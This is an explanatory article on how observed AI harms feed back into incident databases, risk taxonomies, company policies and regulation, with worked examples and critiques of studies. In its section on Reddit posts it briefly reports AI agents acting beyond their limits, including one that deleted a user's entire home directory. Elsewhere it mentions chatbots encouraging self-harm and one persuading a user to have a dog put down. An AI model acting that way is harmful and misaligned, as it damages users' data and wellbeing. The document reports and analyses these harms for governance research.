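# How observed AI harms change risk taxonomies, company policies and regulation

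## What is a feedback loop between AI harms and the rules meant to prevent them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harms that their developers did not find before release. In AI governance, a feedback loop is the process in which such a harm leads to a change in a list of AI risks, a company policy or a law, and someone then checks whether the harm became rarer. Users, relatives, doctors and journalists notice the harm. Researchers and volunteers keep public records of AI failures, safety staff inside companies adjust products and internal rules, and officials write and enforce laws. These people rarely work for the same organisation, and information about a harm is often lost as it passes between them.

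Much of the thinking about this feedback loop comes from commercial aviation, where investigators have for decades used shared databases to record accidents and lesser events, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) proposed a similar archive for AI. Air deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor credited partly to aviation's record-keeping. AI companies had no such shared record and kept making the same mistakes. McGregor also noted that aircraft operate in a well-defined setting while people use AI almost anywhere, so an archive of AI failures has to accommodate kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

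### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers test their systems with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored answers, and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that both methods look for failures somebody has already anticipated, under controlled conditions. Release brings uses that nobody planned for, attackers with plenty of time, and behaviour that appears only in real surroundings. In one of McGregor's early examples, a social network's translation feature turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested the user. In another, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus.

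Testing can also miss faults because they are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. A developer who tests ten thousand conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing that answer. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times daily. More testing would catch more of these faults but not all of them, since testers can only try the conversations they think of writing.

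### Harm, risk, incident and near miss

Harm is damage or loss that has already happened, while risk concerns harm that may happen. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. Even specialists can confuse the two terms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) found a Microsoft taxonomy that listed "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something else goes wrong. They suspect that this confusion sometimes suits companies, which can talk about speculative risks to avoid answering for damage already done. They also use the term loosely themselves, describing risks as negative impacts that "will occur", although many risks never do.

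An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system led to harm. The roughness matters, because the two best-known definitions draw the line in different places. Perset and Aranda wrote theirs for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. For the OECD an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

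- injury or other damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to one of these harms but did not. This includes near misses.

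The AI Incident Database (AIID), the public archive that grew out of McGregor's proposal, counts some near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether each claim is true. To judge whether AI was implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

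The AIID and the OECD would classify one of the guide's examples differently. A scammer clones the voice of someone the victim trusts, and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers money. The AIID would record an incident, while the OECD would record a hazard because no money moved. The AIID counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A case where a nearby worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot therefore qualifies, but one where the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This rule keeps ordinary safe operation out of the archive, but it also discards evidence about how often a safeguard was all that prevented an injury.

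Anyone comparing counts under the two definitions must therefore separate out the near misses first. Laws use even narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act, to define what companies must report.

### Seven steps, and one invented case

The loop has seven steps: someone notices a harm, reports it, classifies it, investigates why it happened, decides what to do, makes the change, and checks whether the change worked. Sidhu and colleagues, whose survey covers the steps up to and including the investigation of causes, warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

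A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a language model that it rents from an AI developer. Early in a conversation, a customer mentions that she takes a blood thinner. About forty messages later, she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the chatbot says yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and within a week she is in hospital.

**Notice.** The pharmacy's systems raise no alarm. The answer was polite and fluent, and it would have been right for most customers. The woman's daughter scrolls back through the conversation and connects the answer to the bleeding. People often notice such failures first, even where companies have good monitoring tools. Yan and colleagues, in an analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. If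 the daughter had not looked, the bleeding would have been treated as a medical misfortune and the loop would never have started.

**Report.** The daughter tells the pharmacy what happened through a complaint form, which goes to customer service, where the natural response is an apology and a voucher. The complaint reaches the pharmacy's safety team and the model's developer only because one employee forwards it. If it stopped at customer service, the chatbot would keep giving other customers the same advice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the path of a report as a design problem, which includes who submits and receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

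The safety team has to **classify** the event by choosing a heading and a severity. "Wrong medical information" would put it beside similar cases, while "customer dissatisfaction" would separate it from them. Careful readers disagree about these choices more than one might expect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, asked two experts to rate the severity of harm in ten incidents using the same written instructions. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the task was no harder than what a pharmacy's staff would face. When classification goes wrong, three complaints about the same fault end up in three different files and nobody sees a pattern.

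**Investigate.** A root-cause analysis looks for the technical and organisational conditions that made an incident possible. Here the logs show that the model never received the customer's early messages. A month before, engineers had saved money by shortening the part of the conversation that the pharmacy's software passes to the model. Nobody reran the medication tests, because the company's safety policy required them only when the model itself changed. Sidhu and colleagues note that an investigation like this needs both technical logs of what the system received and did and organisational records of who approved which modification. Without them, the team would have seen a wrong answer and blamed the model. Both kinds of record are awkward to keep, and conversation logs hold the sort of health information that privacy rules encourage companies to delete.

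Someone with authority now has to **decide** what to do. The pharmacy could add a warning label, pay for the longer memory again, or stop the chatbot from discussing medicines at all, which would also deprive customers of correct answers. Many investigations end at this point with a sound document that nobody with a budget acts on, so the danger remains even though the company knows about it.

**Change.** The pharmacy decides to have its software keep a running list of each customer's medicines and send that list to the model with every message. It also rewrites its testing rule. Even a firm decision can fail if, for instance, the engineers update the website but forget the phone app.

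**Check.** In the half-year before the change, pharmacists reviewing the logs found 30 missed warnings about drug interactions in 200,000 conversations about medicines. In the half-year after it, they found 20 in 50,000. The count fell by a third, but the rate rose from 15 to 40 per 100,000 because far fewer customers asked the chatbot about medicines. The number of conversations, called the exposure, is the denominator of the rate. A company that skipped this check, or used only the raw count, would announce a success instead of going back to the logs.

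### What the loop can change, and how fast

The loop can change risk taxonomies, company policies and regulation. A risk taxonomy is an organised set of categories for the harms AI may cause or the ways it may fail. Its maintainers might add a category for chatbots that lose safety-relevant facts in long conversations. The pharmacy's testing rule is an example of company policy. In regulation, a health authority could require every operator of a medical chatbot to retest after any change in what the model receives.

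Companies can move fastest. Engineers can change a chatbot's instructions within hours, and a company can rewrite an internal policy whenever its managers agree. But these changes protect only that company's customers, and the company can reverse them just as quickly. The people who maintain taxonomies can revise them whenever they spot a gap, and the second version of the AIID's guide, from October 2026, added terms for AI agents and coding assistants. They have a reason to hold back, because each revision makes older records harder to compare with newer ones. Public bodies are slower still. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months over the non-binding definitions of incident and hazard alone. Legislation needs drafting, votes and time for companies to prepare, but once in force it also applies to companies that would not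 have changed voluntarily.

Responses to a harm differ in depth as well as speed. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two American scholars of organisational behaviour, distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people detect and correct an error while keeping the organisation's existing policies and goals. In double-loop learning, the correction extends to the underlying policies, norms and goals. Argyris often used a thermostat as an example. Switching the heating on and off to hold a set temperature is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would also involve checking whether the set temperature was right.

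The pharmacy did both. Its list of medicines corrected an error and left the rules as they were. Its new testing rule, which requires fresh tests after any change to the model's input, replaced a standard that the engineers had fully followed when they caused the harm. Had the company stopped at the list, the next cost-saving change could have created a different problem, again with everyone following the rules. Most errors need only a repair, though, and a company that rewrites its policy after every complaint will soon have rules that nobody can follow. Argyris and Schön, however, thought organisations were reasonably good at single-loop learning and poor at double-loop learning, in part because people avoid raising facts that would embarrass colleagues or call an established policy into question.

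### The public incident databases

Outsiders mostly learn about AI harms from four public collections. One of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID), takes submissions from the public, usually links to news stories or court documents, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new event or adds a report to an existing entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions made up to spring 2026.

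The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it is compiled automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a news service groups articles into events, language models label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and a further model merges duplicates. In late October 2026 the monitor listed about 18,515 incidents and hazards together. The hazard category is broad, and one entry from that month is a news report about South Korean plans to have AI-enabled submarines by the 2040s.

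AIAAIC, which Pownall founded, is a hand-curated repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to label them by risk, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified 1,600 incidents.

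These totals overlap, so adding them up would count many events twice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened the OECD's records for harm that had occurred, merged the duplicates, and arrived at 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. Nearly all of the records originated in news reports. The pharmacy customer's case would not appear in any of these databases unless her daughter had gone to a newspaper or a court as well as filling in the complaint form.

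## How are harms noticed after release, and what do the counts mean?

The company that runs an AI system can learn of a harm through automated monitors or customer complaints. Journalists, researchers, courts and people posting online can also bring harms to light. Each channel picks up different harms. The public databases draw almost entirely on sources outside the company, so their totals depend on which harms outsiders tend to notice as well as on how much harm occurs.

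### Automated monitors and complaints

Large developers monitor their systems in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which screen users' messages and the model's answers during the conversation. Slower, more thorough programs then check the conversations that the fast ones flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed. More sensitive settings produce more alerts for staff to read, and people who spend their day dismissing false alarms start to miss real ones.

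Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described monitoring what their models produce, and six described a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described tools for tracing AI output or behaviour downstream, in products that other companies build. A company may do more than its framework mentions, but a lack of such tools matters in a case like the pharmacy's, where the model's developer would see a polite answer about ibuprofen and never learn that the customer bled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) catalogued such gaps for NIST, the US standards agency, after three workshops with practitioners in 2025. NIST describes the field as fragmented.

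The most detailed numbers on how well monitoring works come from Microsoft. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of software.

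One monitor in the study raised an alert when more than 4 per cent of calls to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor catches a service that has stopped answering but misses one that answers promptly and wrongly, because the call itself succeeds. Users were often the ones who reported those cases. Monitors also had a higher false-alarm rate than people (11.0 per cent of the incidents they raised, compared with 6.6 per cent). But engineers resolved monitor-detected incidents faster, partly because the alerts often came with diagnostic information and a link to instructions.

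"People" in this study includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents were technical faults such as slow service or failed deployments. Among the serious cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5 per cent involved bad output or faulty content filters. The 38.3 per cent is therefore the share of service faults that monitors missed. Monitors probably miss a larger share of injuries, which happen away from the screen and are not recorded in server logs.

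### Journalists, researchers and courts

Providers may not be able to detect some harms, particularly those spread thinly over many people, and then depend on someone affected to report them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six stages, fewer than two in a hundred would reach the database.

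Most recorded incidents come from journalists, who favour sudden and shocking events. An American chatbot that produces an outrageous answer has a good chance of being recorded, especially if the answer goes viral and the company apologises. The framework contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. None of those people can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

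Outside researchers can look for problems without waiting for someone to be harmed. When the framework's team searched the AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve entries from 2025, three of which were reports of safety tests. Such tests show how a chatbot responds when someone pushes it, but not how often ordinary users get the same response. Eight of the eleven developers that Sidhu and colleagues surveyed also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, though these programmes mostly cover security.

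Courts are slow, but a judge can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages that the other channels cannot obtain. Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits of this kind. A settlement compensates the family but usually ends the case before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

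### How often does the company find out first?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to use the AIID to find out how harms are noticed after release. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. The companies' own monitoring had detected 24, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456.

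Mumtaz and colleagues then checked each incident against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary risk framework from NIST. In 77.1 per cent of incidents they found no evidence of post-market monitoring, the continuing surveillance that Article 72 of the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. They counted 87.5 per cent of the incidents that companies had detected themselves as fully or partly compliant with that article, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest. They infer from this roughly 17-fold gap that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance and "plausibly a direct contributor to it".

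The compliance figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Software produced them by searching public reports for keywords, but a journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention the developer's monitoring plan, even if one exists. Most of these companies also could not have broken the law in question. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, more than four years after the earliest incidents in the sample, and its monitoring duty for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when the study appeared in May 2026.

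The 17-fold gap also results partly from how compliance was measured. The software judged compliance with Article 72 by looking for monitoring keywords and at how the incident had come to light, so an incident scored better if the company had detected it itself. Mumtaz and colleagues report that a gap this size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but a significance test cannot correct for using detection both to group the incidents and to score them. On NIST's framework, where more of the coding concerns what the company did after the harm, the gap was far smaller, at 95.8 per cent against 58.1 per cent.

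The 5 per cent figure is sounder, as long as it isn't read as the share of all harms that companies detect. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, a company that finds a fault and quietly fixes it seldom makes the news, so a database built from news stories holds mostly failures that companies did not catch. Microsoft's internal records have the opposite bias. They include thousands of faults that no newspaper would cover, and monitors raised 61.7 per cent of them. The share of harms to people that companies detect could be almost anywhere between these figures, or outside them.

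### What people post online

Many people post online about a bad experience with AI without ever complaining to the company. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such posts could serve as an early warning. The team, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, from January 2025 to June 2026. They left out posts of fewer than 50 words. They also left out comments, because their data contained only some of them.

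A language model then picked out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI, including fears about future harm if the writer was clearly distressed. It summarised each post and listed the concepts in it, such as leaked passwords or excessive flattery. After merging similar concepts in batches, it arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy, so that the categories would come from users rather than experts. Finally, the model assigned every post to one or more categories.

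Frustration with a product was by far the largest category, at 45 per cent of posts, and much of it was routine grumbling. False or inaccurate output accounted for 16 per cent and psychological distress for 14 per cent. The subcategories were more informative. Delivery drivers and data labellers complained about pay algorithms they found unpredictable and deceptive. Posts about AI agents acting out of control rose steeply in early 2026, and one user returned to find that an agent had deleted the entire home directory. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. Two peaks in these posts were visible within days, one in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and the other in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

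Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the 24 subdomains of MIT's risk taxonomy, which was compiled from expert literature. The categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3. One of the missing subdomains was the concentration of power, which few people experience as a specific event that happened to them.

The filter was less accurate than its headline scores suggest. The researchers checked it on 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their scores imply that 15 of the selected posts were not about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 may not belong there. The scores also imply that the filter wrongly rejected one post. Rowe and colleagues calculate from this that it catches 97 per cent of relevant posts, but their calculation treats selected and rejected posts as equally common. In the full collection, rejected posts may outnumber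 selected ones by nearly nine to one. If the same 2 per cent of all rejected posts were relevant, the filter would have missed about 100,000 and caught closer to 80 per cent. One wrongly rejected post is too little evidence to establish the true share.

The rise in posts over time may partly come from how the team chose its forums. It picked those with a high share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, which favoured forums where the subject had recently become common. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues present their method as a way to find harms that deserve closer study. That limit is sensible, because one unpopular update can set off thousands of posts while a wrongly refused loan may produce none.

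### Why a count is not a rate

The pharmacists who reviewed the chatbot's logs could find the missed warnings for themselves. Anyone working from public reports sees only the harms that somebody reported, so the count depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in one year and it causes two harms per million uses, or 20 harms in total. If 5 per cent of them become public, the databases record one. The next year, people use the system 40 million times and a safety fix halves the harm rate. Journalists have also become interested in the system, and 20 per cent of harms now become public.

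| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | ×4 |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 | ×½ |
| Actual harms | 20 | 40 | ×2 |
| Share reported | 5% | 20% | ×4 |
| Reports | 1 | 8 | ×8 |

A journalist could truthfully write that reported incidents had risen eightfold, and the company could reply, also truthfully, that the risk per use had halved, even though twice as many people were hurt. An engineer checking whether the fix worked needs the rate of harm per use, and a health service planning for the victims needs the number of actual harms, but the count of reports shows neither.

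Real counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of all reported incidents. The generators may have become more harmful, far more people may be using them, or deepfakes may just attract news coverage. MIT warns that the tracker's data come from voluntary reports and have some sampling bias.

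Incident counts sometimes exceed the number of separate events. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports a search of the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, which found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can be counted as a new event.

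The framework's remedy is to estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. A harm is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use falls. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both are falling. If the evidence is too poor to tell, the harm is "unclassifiable". The team gave this label to cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers do not publish how often they try and fail.

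They tried the method on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from around 60 per cent to 33 per cent. After allowing for uncertainty, the team put the probability of "mitigating" at 59 per cent, "unclassifiable" at 32 per cent and "escalating" at 10 per cent.

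This estimate relies heavily on data from one company. OpenAI had published the proportion of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, about 0.15 per cent, and its own ratings of how well successive models responded. The team applied both to every chatbot in the country, including companion apps popular with teenagers. If other companies improved more slowly than OpenAI said it had, the real fall in the harm rate was smaller. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million bad responses led to an injury.

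### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies are used to acting on case counts that are late and incomplete. During the COVID-19 pandemic they often could not say how many people were infected, but they could judge whether an outbreak was growing or receding and choose measures to match. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply the same thinking to AI. They propose that each type of harm passes through up to six phases:

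1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, although some may have gone unnoticed.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use of the system, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate has settled at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have reduced how often they happen and how severe they are.
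6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild relative to use.

A harm can also move back to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide the response. A rare harm may only need monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one could justify an immediate investigation.

Before placing a harm in a phase, Abraham and colleagues try to remove three distortions from the count. They correct for delay by working out how long past incidents took to reach the press, then adding the recent incidents that probably haven't been reported yet. They correct for exposure by dividing by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Where media attention is a problem, they use the volume of Google searches on the topic to estimate how much of a rise in reports reflects public interest. They then use simple rules to assign a phase based on how high the adjusted figure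 is and whether it is rising.

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to test this, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the AIID that occurred between July 2014 and February 2025 and had generated 565 reports. The mean delay between incident and report was 170 days, but some very late articles raise that average, and the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. Even so, the most recent months of press data are always incomplete.

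The press-based record barely resembled the mandatory one. The AIID never added more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. From 2019 onwards, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Shifting the press data by up to six months, in case it was late, raised this to 0.20 at best. When Abraham and colleagues applied the phase rules to each series separately, the results matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

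The two records moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations because one of its cars had struck and dragged a pedestrian. The suspension was one of 17 interventions that Abraham and colleagues examined. Cruise's reported collisions fell almost to zero, but press coverage surged, so the suspension looks like an increase in risk in the press data.

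Part of the mismatch arises because the two records cover different things. The 75 incidents include Tesla cases in which a human driver was supposed to be supervising, some events outside California, and a navigation app's failure during a wildfire. A press sample restricted to driverless cars in California might have matched the official record better. California's collision count also needs adjusting for miles driven. In the four years with mileage data, press-recorded incidents per million miles fell slightly while the raw count stayed flat. Growth in driving may have hidden an improvement, but the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

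Abraham and colleagues conclude that a model cannot determine the phase from press data alone. They would leave the final judgement to a panel of experts, who would treat the model's output as one piece of evidence. Experts know things that the counts leave out, such as which companies operate in which cities and whether a human was at the wheel. To illustrate, Abraham and colleagues read the incident reports themselves, set aside the Tesla cases, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022, and Cruise's departure after the October 2023 accident. Two of these corresponded to important shifts in the official collision data.

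This is weak evidence of what experts can do. Abraham and colleagues were judging their own proposal, in a paper that had already analysed the official data. They also assumed that companies would rarely let their cars become less safe, which is one of the things monitoring is meant to check. They acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Members of an independent panel might also disagree with each other, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two severity raters did.

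There is demand for such verdicts. In early 2026 the AIID's blog declared that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. There is no official count for deepfakes to check the claim against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that the adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. Their six-phase rules classed the period since then as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "endemic, unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside intervention had reduced the underlying risk. The correction is reasonable, and they want experts to make corrections of this kind. But it makes the published phase depend on a prior opinion about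 whether safeguards work, which is what a regulator would consult the phases to find out.

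## How do observed harms change lists of AI risks?

Following a harm through the phases that Abraham and colleagues propose requires first deciding which events count as the same kind of harm. Risk taxonomies supply those groupings, and people build them in two main ways. Some collect the risks that researchers and officials have already described in print and sort them into categories. Others label records of real incidents and add a category whenever an incident fits none of the existing ones. The first method can include harms that have not happened yet. The second leaves those out, along with any harms that went unnoticed or unreported, but each of its categories is based on at least one real case.

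MIT's AI Risk Repository is a large example of the first approach. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six categories. One researcher tried to fit 100 risks from the collected literature into it. The risks that didn't fit mostly concerned technical failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance, so the team added a seventh category and several subcategories. The researcher then tried another 100 risks, and the team revised the list again. The team never sorted incidents, so a real harm could influence the result only if a published framework had already covered it.

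AIAAIC combined the two approaches when its old categories became hard to manage, partly because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought new kinds of harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, report that more than 25 volunteers drafted a replacement from existing taxonomies, human rights charters and the repository's cases, which numbered about 1,500. Volunteers then labelled cases individually, compared their answers, and rewrote definitions where they disagreed. After months of this work, the taxonomy had nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

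### What 499 incidents added

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, test fairly directly what incidents can add to an existing list. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC records and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. For each incident, two researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. Their starting list of harms merged those of Weidinger and Abercrombie, and their list of failures came mainly from an earlier study of 283 incidents. The two trained together on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

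When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed that someone had. In one incident a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to discover kinds of harm, but it makes the totals less reliable as counts of actual harm.

Li and colleagues changed the lists in four ways. They added one harm, "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-generated material floods a space meant for human work and somebody has to sift through it. They split "implementation failures" into hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), failures of common sense, and failures to meet the expectations of a particular setting. They turned privacy, a single harm in both of their main sources, into a broad category with subtypes. They also re-weighted the list by how often each entry occurred. Researchers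 can also change taxonomies by merging categories, as MIT's team did with two of Weidinger's, leaking private information and correctly inferring it.

Li and colleagues found that failures in how people used the systems contributed to 301 incidents, compared with 118 for failures in development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. An incident could involve several failures. Malicious use alone contributed to 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes, while failed safety guardrails contributed to 13. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system. Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite in 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, since a deepfake's victim is rarely the person who made it. But Velázquez's team labelled their incidents with a language model and Li's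 team labelled theirs by hand, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Finding only one new harm in 499 incidents suggests that the existing lists were already fairly complete, but the method also makes that result more likely. People who start with a long list tend to fit most things into it. Rowe and colleagues avoided this problem with their Reddit posts by giving the language model no list. Both databases also treat an incident as a single event, so a gradual decline in people's critical thinking would be unlikely to appear in either, however severe it became.

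### One incident in two taxonomies

Li and colleagues' example of an overburdened ecosystem involves several magazines that received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors closed the online submission portals. The case looks quite different in the two taxonomies:

| | MIT's taxonomies | Li and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm or risk | Devaluation of human effort, or fraud | Overburdening ecosystems |
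| Cause | A human, intentionally, after release | Undisclosed or unwelcome use |
| Who was harmed | Not recorded | An organisation that was not using the AI |

MIT's coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, but no subdomain fits this case well. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers creative work that loses value because AI can produce it, but the editors' immediate problem was their workload. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes cheating for personal advantage, which some of the people who sent in stories were doing. "Pollution of information ecosystem" fits in name only, because its definition concerns personalised misinformation that leaves people in separate realities.

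The choice of category can affect which remedies users of the taxonomy consider. A publisher who finds the case under fraud may buy software to detect cheats, while one who finds it under devaluation may think about how writers earn a living. Li and colleagues' category draws attention to the portal, where limiting submissions might help more than either approach.

The pharmacy customer's case shows a different gap. MIT's taxonomy sorts by type of risk rather than type of harm, so it has no separate category for physical injury. The chatbot's advice about ibuprofen would come under "false or misleading information" or "lack of capability or robustness", along with errors that hurt nobody. Mylius (2025) found this problem when applying the taxonomy to the AIID's records in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, and added a separate severity scale for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm,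 financial loss and damage to property. The taxonomy does have a subdomain for the welfare and rights of AI systems, because two published frameworks discussed the subject.

### Where the MIT repository's changes came from

The repository has two parts that change at different speeds. One is a database of risks copied from published frameworks, which the team expands regularly. The other is the taxonomy used to sort them, which has barely changed. The additions in this table come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025):

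| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added (approximate) | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 24 |

The approximate numbers of risks added in each update total more than the 1,725 that Slattery and colleagues report in the March 2026 version of their paper, so they show only roughly how large each update was.

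Anyone can recommend a document to the MIT AI Risk Repository through a form on its website. According to the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens the document, a single author then extracts and sorts the risks it describes, and the team keeps a public record of what it accepted and rejected. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of the next 78. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

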